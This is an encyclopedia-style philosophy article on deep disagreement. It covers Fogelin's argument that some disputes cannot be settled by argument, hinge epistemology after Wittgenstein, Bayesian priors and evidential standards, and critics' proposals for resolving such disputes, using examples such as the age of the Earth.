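# Deep Disagreement over Frameworks, Priors and Standards of Evidence

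## What makes a disagreement deep

A deep disagreement is a dispute that comes from a clash between the parties' frameworks, meaning the background beliefs, methods and standards they use to judge particular claims. Two people in such a dispute can agree on many ordinary facts and still make no progress, because they differ over what those facts are evidence for, or over what counts as evidence at all. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) introduced the term to philosophers and argued that no rational procedure can settle such disputes. Philosophers have since debated what these disputes consist in and whether Fogelin was right.

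The most common example is now a dispute about the age of the Earth. A young-earth creationist holds that the Earth is about 6,000 years old, based on a literal reading of the Bible, while a geologist holds that it is several billion years old, based on rocks, fossils and radioactive decay. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, describes two neighbours who disagree in this way. Henry is an evangelical who also suspects scientists of misleading the public, and Richard is an atheist who accepts the scientific account. Both offer reasons and each tells the other that his denial is unjustified, but going over the reasons again changes neither man's mind.

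Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, counts the dispute between a creationist and a scientist over the age of the Earth among the cases that philosophers currently treat as typical. In his own theory of such disputes, he alters it in three ways. In the first version, the creationist accepts one geological method as able to overrule scripture, and the two apply it and agree on an age of billions of years. In the second, the scientist accepts one biblical passage as able to overrule scientific evidence, and they consult it and agree on 6,000 years. In the third, both trust a religious leader who also trained as a geologist, and believe whatever this person reports. None of the three versions seems deep, although the parties start just as far apart on the age of the Earth. The original dispute lacks a source that both would allow to settle it.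 The shared source need not be a good one, since the biblical passage ends the dispute by leading both people to a false belief.

This lack separates deep disagreement from several things that resemble it. Fogelin remarks that a disagreement can be intense without being deep. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, explores the possibility that deep disagreements are no more fruitless than others, in which case something else must explain why so much political argument is fruitless. A dispute can also be hopeless because one party is what Fogelin calls pig-headed, clinging to a position against reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. An impartial spectator could identify that fault, but may find no such fault in a deep disagreement, because both parties may be consistent, careful and free of prejudice.

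A disagreement can last a long time without being deep. Two physicists may differ for decades because nobody can yet run the experiment that would decide between them, even though they agree on what its results would show. A disagreement that arises because two people use a word in different senses isn't deep either, and should end once they notice. Henry and Richard, however, mean the same thing by the age of the Earth, and at least one of them is wrong about it.

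Philosophers also distinguish deep disagreement from peer disagreement, in which the parties have the same evidence and are equally able to judge it. The usual example is a restaurant bill. In Ranalli's version, Johnny makes the total $20 and Maria makes it $22. Johnny changes his mind when Maria shows him the bill again or he finds his mistake, and the rest of his beliefs are unaffected. Philosophers ask what each should think before they check. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) sets out the philosopher Richard Feldman's answer, which is that a peer's contrary opinion is itself evidence against one's own. It is doubtful how far this applies to disagreements about the age of the Earth. Feldman allows that the opinion of someone who is not a peer can also count for something, depending on the circumstances. But the geologist and the creationist disagree even about whether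 the other is a peer, because the geologist thinks the creationist relies on a source that is worthless for dating rocks, and the creationist thinks the same of the geologist's instruments.

A disagreement like Henry and Richard's also spreads to other questions, so they have to disagree about fossils, mountain ranges and the honesty of geologists too. As Ranalli points out, a dispute over a single rock can represent the whole conflict, but it doesn't have to. Two people who share a geological outlook might differ over the same rock, one citing its minerals and the other its position near the surface, and little else they believe would depend on the answer.

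### Rival accounts of depth

One account of deep disagreement draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes, *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein compared some convictions, now called hinge commitments, to hinges that must stay fixed for doubt and justification to be possible. The usual examples are that the Earth has existed for more than a few minutes and that memory is broadly reliable. On this account, a disagreement is deep when the parties' hinge commitments clash. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, the creationist's hinge is the proposition that the Bible is the most reliable basis for general beliefs about humankind and the cosmos, and the scientifically informed person has no such hinge. Hinge theorists differ over whether anyone can have reasons for a hinge, and their answers affect what they can say about settling deep disagreements.

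The philosopher Michael Lynch and others hold that deep disagreements are about epistemic principles, which are general statements that some source or method, such as observation or scripture, yields justified belief. The geologist relies on observation to learn about the distant past, while the creationist treats scripture as the final authority. Principles this basic can be defended only by relying on them, so neither party can offer the other a reason that doesn't assume his own principle. The account explains why the disagreement spreads to other questions, since a principle about a source affects every question that source is used to answer. It fits moral disputes less well. Fogelin's own examples were abortion and affirmative action quotas, and two people can agree on when a fetal heartbeat begins, and on how to find out, yet disagree about whether the fetus is a person. Ranalli concludes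 that the account improves on the hinge theory in some respects but does not easily cover the variety of deep disagreements.

The two accounts may not describe a single phenomenon. Melchior argues that philosophers have treated "deep disagreement" as a common concept whose meaning a theory should capture, like "knowledge", although Fogelin stipulated the term. Later writers applied it to different cases. Feldman had hard philosophical questions in mind, while others think first of creationists and conspiracy theorists, and no shared intuition can decide whose examples are right. Disagreements over hinges and disagreements over principles may both exist and be deep for different reasons. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two models in Fogelin's essay. In the "logical" model, the parties disagree about a belief that no sound reason can support or refute. In the "dialectical"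 model, every belief could in principle be justified, but reasons drawn from one system of beliefs are unacceptable to someone who holds the other. It might then be possible to settle disputes of one kind but not the other.

Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement" and study *rationally irresolvable disagreement* instead, with clashes over hinges and over principles as two of its possible forms. This is clearer, because one can define a rationally irresolvable dispute without first defining a hinge, but it makes irresolvability true by definition. Ranalli holds that a theory of deep disagreement should leave open whether reason can settle such disputes, since showing that it cannot takes a substantial argument. Melchior replies that a theory of the subject ought to include a view on its central question. Ranalli's approach is better for anyone who wants to know how these disputes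 end. If a clash of frameworks makes a dispute deep, one can discover that some deep disputes were settled, whereas defining depth as irresolvability rules this out.

### Priors and the weight of evidence

Probability theory can separate two components of a framework. The first is the prior, the probability that a person gives a claim before considering new evidence. The second is the evidential standard, a rule about what counts as evidence for a claim and how much it counts. The likelihood ratio expresses the weight that a standard gives to a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

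Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4/5:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the evidence. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a claim given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence given the claim, times the prior probability of the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this expression by the corresponding one for the claim's denial cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves the odds form.

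In an example with invented numbers, a geologist and a doubter disagree about whether a rock is more than 6,000 years old. The geologist starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour and the doubter with odds of 1 to 100. A laboratory then reports a great age for the rock, and both accept that such a report is 20 times more probable if the rock is old than if it is young. The geologist's odds rise to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. The doubter's odds rise to 1 to 5, which takes the probability from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. They still disagree, but the report has multiplied both people's odds by the same factor, and one more independent report of equal weight would lead the doubter to think the rock is probably old.

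In another of Ranalli's versions, Henry believes that evil forces have corrupted the dating method to deceive people. If the doubter believed this too, they would expect the laboratory to report a great age whatever the age of the rock. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 100 even after a thousand more reports.

A large difference in priors need not make a disagreement deep if the parties weigh the evidence alike. The disagreement may become deep when they give different weights to everything that might decide the question. They can argue about the weights, for instance by testing the laboratory on objects whose age they already know. But the test requires a record of ages that both accept, and if one of them rejects the record, they need evidence about the record. Unless this chain reaches something both already accept, the argument about the weights fails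 in the same way as the argument about the rock.

### What counts as resolving a disagreement

Much of the quarrel over whether reason can settle deep disagreements comes from different uses of "settle". Melchior's theory of rationally irresolvable disagreement distinguishes two senses in which people can resolve a disagreement rationally. They resolve it in the *objective* sense if they use a proper method for finding out whether the claim is true and, as a result, both form the same attitude to the claim, which the method's result supports. They resolve it in the *subjective* sense if both believe that the method is proper and, as a result, both form the same attitude, which each believes to be rational. Two people who trust a crystal ball can resolve a disagreement in the subjective sense by consulting it. So can a creationist and a scientist who both defer to a biblical passage about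 the age of the Earth, though few would call their method proper.

On this theory, a disagreement is resolvable if a suitable method is available to the parties, and availability comes in degrees. If the parties run out of petrol on the way to an expert they both trust, their dispute is still resolvable. At the other extreme are disputes that no method will ever resolve.

He argues by elimination that only the subjective sense yields an interesting kind of irresolvability. If no proper method existed, two perfectly rational people would both suspend judgment, and so they would agree. If both accepted a method as proper and one ignored its result, that would be ordinary stubbornness. In the remaining case, both parties follow their own standards faithfully, but there is no available method that both believe is proper. The theory holds those standards fixed. Someone who joined the other's community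 and absorbed its standards through education might come to agree, but that would be a conversion, a change of framework that the old standards did not require. On these definitions, the dispute over the age of the Earth is objectively resolvable, because geology has proper methods for dating it, and subjectively irresolvable as long as the creationist rejects those methods.

Feldman's optimism depends on another sense of resolution, *joint suspension of judgment*. Henderson explains that Feldman distinguishes resolving a disagreement from resolving the issue. If both parties suspend judgment, the issue remains open, but their attitudes to it no longer differ. Henderson objects that this standard is too weak. Two people may suspend judgment as soon as they learn that they differ, before exchanging any arguments, and then they agree only that the claim is either true or false. She reserves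 "substantial resolution" for cases in which the parties reach common ground on all the propositions that matter to the issue, which is closer to what people want when they have to act on the answer. Melchior adds that suspension suits hard philosophical questions better than the creationist case, where it is implausible that the dispute has been rationally resolved once the geologist also has no opinion on the age of the Earth.

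Sometimes the aim is a *verdict for onlookers*, because the audience's opinion is what matters. Henderson cites Manfred Kraus, who recommends a practice of the Greek sophists in which speakers set opposing positions side by side in deliberate competition, even when the positions have little in common. This makes the positions clearer to listeners. An undecided listener may accept sources that one of the speakers rejects, and can reach a conclusion even if neither speaker changes their mind. But the listener has to judge by some standard, and a speaker who rejects that standard has no reason of their own to accept the verdict.

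Finally, people can reach a *settled policy without agreement*. Ranalli distinguishes what the parties ought to believe from what they have practical reason to do, given that they disagree. A school board has to choose a geology syllabus whether or not the parents agree about the Earth's age. A vote can fix the syllabus for years without changing anyone's beliefs, and parents who lost can abide by it because they accept the vote as a fair way to decide.

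## Fogelin's argument that some disputes cannot be settled by argument

Fogelin addressed his 1985 paper to the informal logic movement, whose members teach students to assess everyday arguments. They had taken up subjects such as abortion with enthusiasm, and some of their work gave him the impression that they thought good technique could resolve such disputes. He doubted this because he held that an argument is more than a list of premises and a conclusion, and that arguing, the activity that produces it, has many purposes and works only in suitable circumstances.

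### What an ordinary argument needs

His example of suitable circumstances is a conversation about errands. A man says he is taking a particular road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion answers that they should leave the supermarket until last, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. The man objects that the traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and the companion replies that it is Saturday. Each remark mentions only a fact or two, yet any of them could end the discussion because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to rotten and frozen ice cream to melted. These shared beliefs and preferences guide the discussion, though neither person mentions them.

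Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, show how much such exchanges leave unstated. In one example, students find a professor's office open and empty, and one thinks she has left for the day. Another, who has just seen her in class, points to a steaming cup of coffee on her desk, and they agree she will be back soon. They take for granted how quickly coffee cools, that hot drinks don't appear on desks by themselves, that nobody leaves one out as a sign of having gone home, and so on without end. If a student lacked much of this knowledge, another brief reason of this kind wouldn't help, and he would need something more like an education.

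An ordinary argument also needs an agreed way of settling differences. Fogelin imagines two people who disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last year. They can look it up. People can show that a record book contains mistakes, but someone who asked why anybody should trust record books at all would get no serious answer. The reliability of official records is part of the framework baseball fans share. Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when the parties share such procedures and a broad background of beliefs and preferences.

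Fogelin then extends the point to the words people use to criticise each other's arguments. Anyone who accuses an opponent of bias has to show that the opponent deliberately suppressed facts that support the other side or count against his own. This works only if both of them can recognise which side the facts support. The same is true of accusing someone of pig-headedness. Fogelin thinks that the whole vocabulary of argument depends on common ground in this way, including the claim that one thing proves another. On his view, a geologist who calls a creationist biased for ignoring radioactive dating is assuming that the creationist accepts such dates as evidence.

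Fogelin uses "framework propositions" to mean the underlying principles that arguments rely on and that are not themselves up for argument. People whose framework propositions clash lack the shared background that argument requires, and argument becomes impossible to the extent that they lack it. They can still use phrases like "this shows" and "that proves", but the phrases no longer serve a purpose.

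### Abortion and affirmative action quotas

Either side of the abortion debate can be criticized for begging the question or slanting the evidence. Fogelin thinks the dispute would persist even if both sides corrected these faults and agreed on the biology, such as when brain waves first appear and when the fetus could survive outside the womb. They might even agree on the sanctity of human life, but they would still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Biological facts don't settle who counts morally, and a principle about how to treat persons applies to the fetus only if the fetus is a person.

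Turner and Wright doubt that the shared moral principle reflects much agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had claimed that both sides agree on the fundamental issue because both accept that life is sacred. Turner and Wright reply that each side understands "sacred" through a very different view of human existence, so their agreement on the sentence may only hide their disagreement.

Fogelin's other case is the use of quotas in affirmative action, which reserve places for members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because some people who benefit have never suffered from prejudice, while others who have suffered from it belong to no favoured group and get nothing. They add that the burden often falls on people who gained nothing from past discrimination and misses many who did gain. Fogelin considers this argument very strong, and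 he thinks the mismatches are too large and too avoidable to dismiss as administrative errors.

Supporters can accept all these facts. They answer that the white majority mistreated people because they were black, so one group owes another a remedy, even if the remedy affects individuals unevenly. The two sides may agree on the history and the statistics and still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin admits he does not see how to decide between these views.

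One of Fogelin's endnotes makes the dispute over quotas look less hopeless. In his experience, everyone sees some force in the argument from individual rights, whereas many see little in the argument from group rights. If so, supporters of quotas already give some weight to their opponents' main argument, and the two sides can argue about how much it deserves.

### Bringing the framework into the open

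Fogelin considers whether the parties could solve the problem by bringing their framework propositions out of the background and discussing them directly. He tries this on abortion. One side says that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg at conception or very shortly afterwards, making it a person. Asked why anyone should believe this, they refer to a religious tradition based on revelation and sustained by faith. The discussion has moved from a single proposition to a system of mutually supporting beliefs, together with models and habits of thought and action, which Fogelin calls, with some reluctance, a form of life.

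Fogelin doesn't think such systems cut people off from each other altogether. A man may believe that conserving natural resources is impious because the second coming is near, and still be an expert on short-term leases. But Fogelin finds no rational procedure for settling the dispute itself, and he quotes Wittgenstein's remark that persuasion comes at the end of reasons.

This reply shows that stating a framework proposition exposes further disagreement, but not that the newly exposed beliefs contain nothing both sides can use. For instance, the believer may care whether earlier authorities in the tradition placed the soul's arrival later, and a historian with no faith can investigate that. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, argues more generally that one can rationally persuade people of an error by tracing consequences of their own beliefs that they find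 distasteful, even if one doesn't share those beliefs. Both sides need the same logic for this, but far less common ground than Fogelin requires.

### How strong the conclusion is

Fogelin claims that argument is impossible in a deep disagreement because the conditions for it do not exist. He means this to go further than saying that argument may fail to settle such a disagreement. He ends with a broader claim, that some disagreements by their nature cannot be resolved rationally.

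The strong thesis is hard to accept literally. Fogelin allows that people can argue well or badly even in deep disagreements, and they could do neither if the conditions for argument were wholly absent. Henderson points out that Fogelin in places states the claim as a matter of degree. As common ground shrinks, argument becomes harder, until in some cases it is impossible in practice, though perhaps not in principle. This version is more plausible, and close to the weak thesis.

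The broader claim follows only if argument is the sole rational way to change one's mind, which Turner and Wright deny. Biologists have good reasons for thinking that every living organism descends from a common ancestor that lived two or three billion years ago, but the reasons involve RNA, mutation rates and the fossil record. An intelligent outsider couldn't assess them just by hearing them from a biologist, and would have to study the subject first. Study changes people's minds "in vast sweeps, not one proposition at a time", and it would be strange to call the result irrational.

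Melchior, by contrast, counts someone who absorbs another community's standards through education as a convert. Turner and Wright would accept the change as rational if the person had learned in a recognised, standard way. They don't extend this to everything people do to resolve their differences, which may include cajoling, social pressure and veiled threats. They also admit that people who disagree deeply may disagree about which ways of learning are standard. For example, a creationist might recommend years of Bible study where a geologist recommends a geology degree.

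### Building common ground during the argument

The strong thesis fits Fogelin's own cases badly. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, observes that the two sides in the abortion and quota debates have been arguing all along, some of them at an exceptionally high level. They share many commitments, though not enough to settle the matter. He also thinks that Wittgenstein's examples are misleading here, because Wittgenstein was concerned with claims that it makes no sense to deny, such as the philosopher G. E. Moore's insistence that he had two hands, while the claims at issue in Fogelin's disputes are open to reasonable doubt.

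Fogelin thinks the parties need shared beliefs before they can argue, whereas Lugg thinks shared belief is mostly a product of successful discussion. He thinks the parties can retreat to neutral ground, but can also bring out hidden strengths in their own views and hidden weaknesses in their opponents', separate ideas they had run together, and revise their positions as problems appear. He agrees with Fogelin that nobody can yet settle the clash over quotas. But he thinks arguments that take no side on group rights may settle it later, and that the parties might meanwhile negotiate a position they can live with. He suggests that debate had already shifted noticeably in that direction, but offers no evidence. Even if it had, the parties might agree on a policy and still disagree about whether groups have moral claims.

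Davson-Galle asks how each of Lugg's methods could work without common ground. Suppose Jill argues that people should not be equal before the law, because they are not equal in intelligence or education. Jack replies that she is using "equal" in two senses. Jill may already know the distinction and have been careless. If she doesn't know it, Jack may be able to show it to her from how she uses the word elsewhere. In both cases he relies on something she accepts. If nothing she accepts reveals the difference, Jack can only put the distinction before her and hope she sees it. Davson-Galle compares this to opening a blind so that someone can see that it is raining. The person now agrees, but not because of any reasons, and Davson-Galle calls the process non-rational.

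"Non-rational" seems the wrong word for looking out of the window, since that is a good way to find out about the weather. But the objection still damages Lugg's case, because some of the steps that create common ground are not arguments, and a person can decline to take them without ignoring any reason that he accepts. Turner and Wright make a similar reply. Quarrels over a new football stadium or a light rail line often end as Lugg describes, because the people involved share so much to begin with. Where people share less, Turner and Wright think it misleading to use the word "argument" for the activity that makes argument possible.

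Plentiful common ground may not be enough to settle a dispute either. In another of Davson-Galle's examples, Jack and Jill share many moral principles and a theory of what morality is, and both rely on direct moral intuition to find out what is right. They disagree only about eating meat. Their intuitions conflict, and their method gives them no way to determine which of them is, as he puts it, morally colour-blind. Fogelin located deep disagreement in whole systems of belief, but here it concerns one proposition. The weak thesis holds for this dispute, although the two have no trouble arguing.

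### Suspending judgment

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman argues against Fogelin's broader claim that deep disagreements have no rational resolution. He holds that a disagreement can be rationally resolved if arguments and evidence could be presented in some way that would make it rational to stop disagreeing. It does not matter whether the people involved would actually stop, since some resist good reasons and others give in too easily.

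He starts with two people who disagree about which team won baseball's World Series in 1955. One found his answer in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other found a different answer in an equally good one. Until they have a reason to prefer one book, both should suspend judgment, regardless of who read what first or how much either has bet. At every stage of an inquiry the evidence favours one answer or neither, so there is always an attitude that both should take.

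Feldman thinks that the same applies to the proposition that groups have moral standing. People can trace its consequences, compare it with similar propositions and consider objections to it. If the evidence turns out to be neutral, they should suspend judgment about it. He also answers several possible defences of Fogelin:

- *The parties may have different evidence.* They can share it, or at least tell each other that they have it, which has much the same force.
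- *A framework proposition may affect what counts as evidence*, so that past harm to a group supports preferential treatment only for people who think that groups have moral claims. But people can discuss what supports what, and suspend judgment about that too.
- *Framework propositions may lie beyond rational assessment.* Yet people change their minds about them because of arguments. And anyone who thought that rival frameworks were equally legitimate would have no ground for believing that his own was correct.

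The baseball example depends on both readers regarding the two encyclopedias as equally good. In a deep disagreement, each party thinks he has reason to trust his own source and not the other's. Feldman's account concerns what the parties should believe, so he can reply that at least one of them is mistaken about this. In Melchior's terms, Feldman may have shown that such disputes are objectively resolvable, but he hasn't given the parties a method that both accept as proper.

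Matheson (2021), in *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution*, links Feldman's question to the Equal Weight View, the view that one should give a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. It implies that reason can resolve deep disagreements between peers. Anyone who finds this unbelievable can treat it as an objection to the view, so critics of Fogelin can't simply assume that the view is true.

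Henderson, who considers joint suspension too thin a resolution, adds that Feldman answers only one reading of Fogelin, on which framework propositions are a special kind of proposition that cannot be assessed by reason. Fogelin may instead have been worried about the lack of common ground, whatever kind of proposition the parties disagree about. Henderson borrows from Isaac Levi a distinction between the agreement from which an inquiry starts and the agreement it produces. If two people suspend judgment at the start and still do after a year of argument, then by Feldman's test their disagreement was resolved throughout, even if the argument added nothing to their common ground. Henderson calls an argument productive if it adds to common ground that bears on the issue, and she takes Fogelin to be asking whether arguments in deep disagreements can be productive.

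Feldman concedes much of this himself. He writes that the *issue* often has no rational resolution, even though governments must adopt policies and people must act. His case against the broader claim therefore does not refute the weak thesis.

### A test case from logic

Most of these exchanges concern invented people or briefly sketched debates. Martin (2019), in *Searching for Deep Disagreement in Logic*, notes that Fogelin's thesis is about real disputes, yet few philosophers have looked for one to test it on. He finds that deep disagreements come in several kinds, so a full test would need a case of each. He begins with the debate among logicians over whether any contradictions are true. Dialetheists hold that some are, and their standard example is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Most logicians conclude that something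 is wrong with the sentence or the reasoning, while dialetheists accept that the sentence is both true and false.

The debate over dialetheism looks like a good candidate for a deep disagreement in Fogelin's sense, because people normally refute a view by deriving a contradiction from it, and a dialetheist doesn't regard every contradiction as a refutation. Martin concludes that the debate is a deep disagreement of one kind, but that the parties can still give each other rationally compelling reasons. If he is right, a clash of framework propositions does not by itself make a dispute rationally unresolvable, contrary to both the strong thesis and the broader claim. The weak thesis could still be true, because compelling reasons may fail to convince. Even if logicians can give each other such reasons, that is little evidence that opponents on abortion can, since logicians share professional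 training.

### Whether every disagreement is deep

Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, denies that deep disagreements are a special class. Philosophers often distinguish them as involving fundamental principles about evidence, but he finds that the usual definitions also admit trivial principles. For example, the principle that Neapolitans are the most reliable judges of thin-crust pizza dough specifies whose word counts as evidence and how much, but nobody thinks it is fundamental. A principle about the best way to find the age of the Earth does not seem very different to him.

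Popa's main argument is that giving reasons cannot settle an actual disagreement. Suppose Cain thinks that Seth should get a promotion, and Abel disagrees. Cain argues that anyone who meets all the criteria should get one, and that Seth meets them all. If Abel accepts all of this, then on Popa's view he never really disagreed. He had forgotten that Seth met the criteria, and Cain has reminded him. If Abel rejects any part of it, they have two disagreements instead of one, and Abel will have the same choice when Cain gives his next argument. Popa concludes that all actual disagreements are deep, and that the ones that argument seems to settle were misunderstandings or lapses of memory.

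This proves too much. Someone can accept the axioms of geometry and the rules of proof, deny a theorem, and change his mind on seeing it proved. He had never worked out that the theorem followed from the axioms, so he hadn't forgotten it. Argument can therefore resolve real disagreements by showing people the consequences of what they already accept.

Popa also proposes another way to resolve disagreements, which he calls a joint experience of facts. In his example, two guests at a house-warming party argue about whether the living room has a fireplace. One knows the house from its previous owner, the other saw it being built, and each can go on defending his reasons indefinitely. It would be more sensible for them to go and look. Popa holds that disagreements are rationally resolved either in this way or by arguing until the parties have reformulated the question as one they can check together.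 He is thus more pessimistic than Fogelin about argument, which he thinks never resolves a disagreement by itself, but more hopeful that disagreements can be resolved rationally.

Both guests trust their eyes, so their frameworks do not conflict over the fireplace. But a creationist and a geologist can look at the same rock and come no closer to agreement. Popa accepts that joint experience has limits, since the guests might disagree about whether the hole in the wall is a fireplace. He also suspects that some long-lasting political, religious and moral disputes contain no facts that the parties could check, and may be irresolvable for that reason. The disputes over abortion and quotas, as Fogelin describes them, seem to be of this sort, because the two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree.

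## Hinge commitments and clashes between them

Fogelin took the idea of a background that nobody argues about from Wittgenstein. *Fogelin's Theory of Deep Disagreements* (Lavorerio 2019) traces Wittgenstein's influence through Fogelin's later books. Wittgenstein thought that anyone, not only people arguing with each other, must leave some things undoubted in order to doubt or justify anything.

An extreme case shows why. Ruth holds that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, archives, worn shoes and people who seem to remember their childhoods. Paul, a historian, shows her a letter dated 1840. She answers that the letter came into existence five minutes ago with the date already on it. He says he remembers reading it last week, and she says that memory is five minutes old too. Nothing Paul can produce will help, because every record and memory would be the same whether Ruth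 is right or wrong, which makes the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule always 1.

### Why a hinge has no grounds

The hinge image comes from remarks 341 to 343 of *On Certainty*, where Wittgenstein writes that people's questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like hinges on which those questions and doubts turn. He adds that leaving certain things undoubted belongs to the logic of scientific investigation. He says the hinges must stay put if the door is to turn, and he rejects the explanation that people make do with assumptions because they can't investigate everything.

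On the explanation he rejects, Paul takes the past for granted to save time, as an accountant might accept a colleague's subtotal that she could check herself. But Paul couldn't check whether there was a past, however long he had, because he would have to consult records or memories, which he has no reason to trust unless there was a past for them to come from. This is why philosophers say that such certainties lack grounds. A ground has to be something one can rely on without already relying on the claim it supports. Insisting wouldn't help Paul either, because, as Wittgenstein points out, someone can say "I know" without knowing.

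Doubt needs a fixed background too. Paul may suspect that the letter is a forgery because papermakers first used its watermark in 1870. If he stopped believing in the past altogether, the watermark would no longer be evidence against the letter. Ruth is in that position because she rejects all records alike, so she has no reason to think one less reliable than another. But she still takes some things for granted, such as her memory of the last five minutes and her grasp of what a minute is.

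In an earlier remark, Wittgenstein observes that people investigate the age of the Earth but not whether it has existed during the last hundred years. In the continuation, quoted in Wright's (2004) *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, he notes that our parents and grandparents have told many of us about that period and asks whether they might be wrong. He imagines someone replying "Nonsense!" and asks whether this is an argument or simply the rejection of an idea. He suggests that allowing for a mistake here would change the role that "mistake" and "truth" play in our lives. Paul ordinarily calls something a mistake when a better record could expose it, but no record could expose the mistake that Ruth attributes to him.

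### Four readings of what a hinge is

Wittgenstein left the notes published as *On Certainty* unrevised, and philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a hinge is. Rodrigues and Silva (2025) argue in *É possível ser otimista sobre desacordos profundos?* ("Is it possible to be optimistic about deep ...") that philosophers' answers to this question largely determine whether they think reason can settle deep disagreements.

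The philosopher Duncan Pritchard treats hinges as *arational*, meaning neither rational nor irrational. As Johnson (2020) sets out his argument in *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, a reason can support or undermine a claim only if one is more certain of the reason than of the claim. Reasons therefore cannot support or undermine what a person is most certain of, yet everyone who weighs reasons must be most certain of something. Pritchard also thinks that beliefs by their nature respond to reasons, so he concludes that hinge commitments are not beliefs. On this reading, Paul and Ruth have conflicting convictions, and Paul can admit to her that he has no grounds for believing in the past, yet go on preparing his lecture on 1840 without the least doubt.

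Ranalli objects to the principle about reasons. Suppose someone sees a red wall, and a friend tells her it is white with red lights shining on it. She may be surer of her eyes than of her friend's word, but his remark should still lower her confidence. If so, a less certain reason can count against a more certain belief. The principle is easier to defend if "most certain" means a probability of exactly 1, because then the prior odds are infinite and no finite likelihood ratio can reduce them. But it then protects only people who are that certain, and evidence can still count against the beliefs of a creationist who is merely very sure of the Bible.

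Crispin Wright thinks that people can have a right, which he calls an *entitlement*, to trust a hinge without evidence. He applies this to cognitive projects, each of which is a question together with a procedure for answering it. For example, Paul wants to know when a treaty was signed, and his procedure is to read the archives. This procedure is legitimate only if the archives come from the past. Because history, geology and ordinary remembering all depend on the same condition, it is a hinge. Wright accepts that nobody can investigate it independently, but he argues that we may trust it because inquiry would otherwise be impossible.

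Johnson notes that, for Wright, this entitlement lapses when someone has reason to think the hinge false. The philosopher Allan Hazlett adds that someone who dogmatically refuses to consider contrary evidence has no entitlement. Wright also holds that being entitled to accept something doesn't make it more likely to be true. The entitlement therefore gives Paul a right to carry on with his work, but no evidence about what was happening six minutes ago.

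Annalisa Coliva holds that hinges are constitutive of rationality. Accepting them is part of weighing evidence, much as moving the bishop diagonally is part of playing chess. Johnson groups her with Pritchard in denying that anyone has even an entitlement to a hinge. But Pritchard thinks that almost any proposition can be a hinge for somebody, whereas Coliva admits only basic certainties, such as Moore's certainty that he has two hands. On Coliva's reading, Ruth has given up what makes evidence about the past possible, rather than adopting a rival standard for it. This is a serious criticism of Ruth's way of thinking, but it doesn't prove that the world is more than five minutes old.

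Danièle Moyal-Sharrock takes hinges to be ways of acting, not propositions. People can put them into words, but they are neither true nor false. "I have a body" expresses a certainty that someone shows by taking a towel from the rail without thinking. Paul's certainty about the past consists in things like looking for his keys where he left them. If Ruth looks for hers in the same way, she shares his hinge, whatever she says about the age of the world.

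Philosophers also disagree about whether a hinge stays a hinge when people discuss it. According to Johnson, Michael Williams thinks that "the world did not begin five minutes ago" is a hinge for historians at work but not for philosophers discussing scepticism, while Pritchard thinks that anyone who holds it as a hinge does so in every setting. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, views like Williams's have an awkward consequence. If disputing a hinge changes the setting, and so stops it being a hinge, two people can't have a deep disagreement about it while they are debating it.

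### Approaching a hinge indirectly

Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, argues that differences between people's hinges don't lead to epistemic relativism, the view that beliefs are rational only relative to one's hinges. They may seem to lead there if hinges determine what counts as a reason, but he thinks hinges differ much less than they appear to. In his view, they all express a single conviction, the über hinge commitment, that one is not radically and fundamentally mistaken in one's beliefs. For example, one person's certainty that she is speaking Chinese and another's that he is speaking English are the same certainty about one's native language, held in different circumstances.

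A hinge can also become an ordinary belief when a person's other beliefs change. People don't normally check whether they have hands, but a patient waking up in hospital after a serious car accident may sensibly look. Pritchard says the same of the certainty that one has never been to the moon. If space travel became common, a person might wonder whether they had been there, just as Pritchard, an Englishman, might wonder whether his parents ever took him through Norwich as a child. He cites Wittgenstein's comparison of such certainties to a river-bed, which shifts slowly and has no sharp boundary with the water moving over it.

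Pritchard also argues that people must share a large number of hinges. He finds in Wittgenstein a view that Donald Davidson later defended, that we can understand other people only if we interpret most of their beliefs as true. If someone denied nearly everything we take for granted, we would be unsure what his words meant. So two people who understand each other well enough to disagree will have both beliefs and hinges in common.

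This suggests an indirect approach to a clash of hinges, which Pritchard calls "side-on". Instead of attacking the other person's hinge head-on, which will achieve nothing, one can start from common ground and give ordinary reasons for changing some of their other beliefs. As those change, the hinge may change too. The other person can do the same, so both risk changing their minds. The process is slow, and some people may be too attached to their outlook to let it happen. Pritchard replies that these obstacles are only practical, while relativism needs an obstacle in principle. In a note, Pritchard suggests that the New Atheist movement failed to engage religious people because it took the head-on approach.

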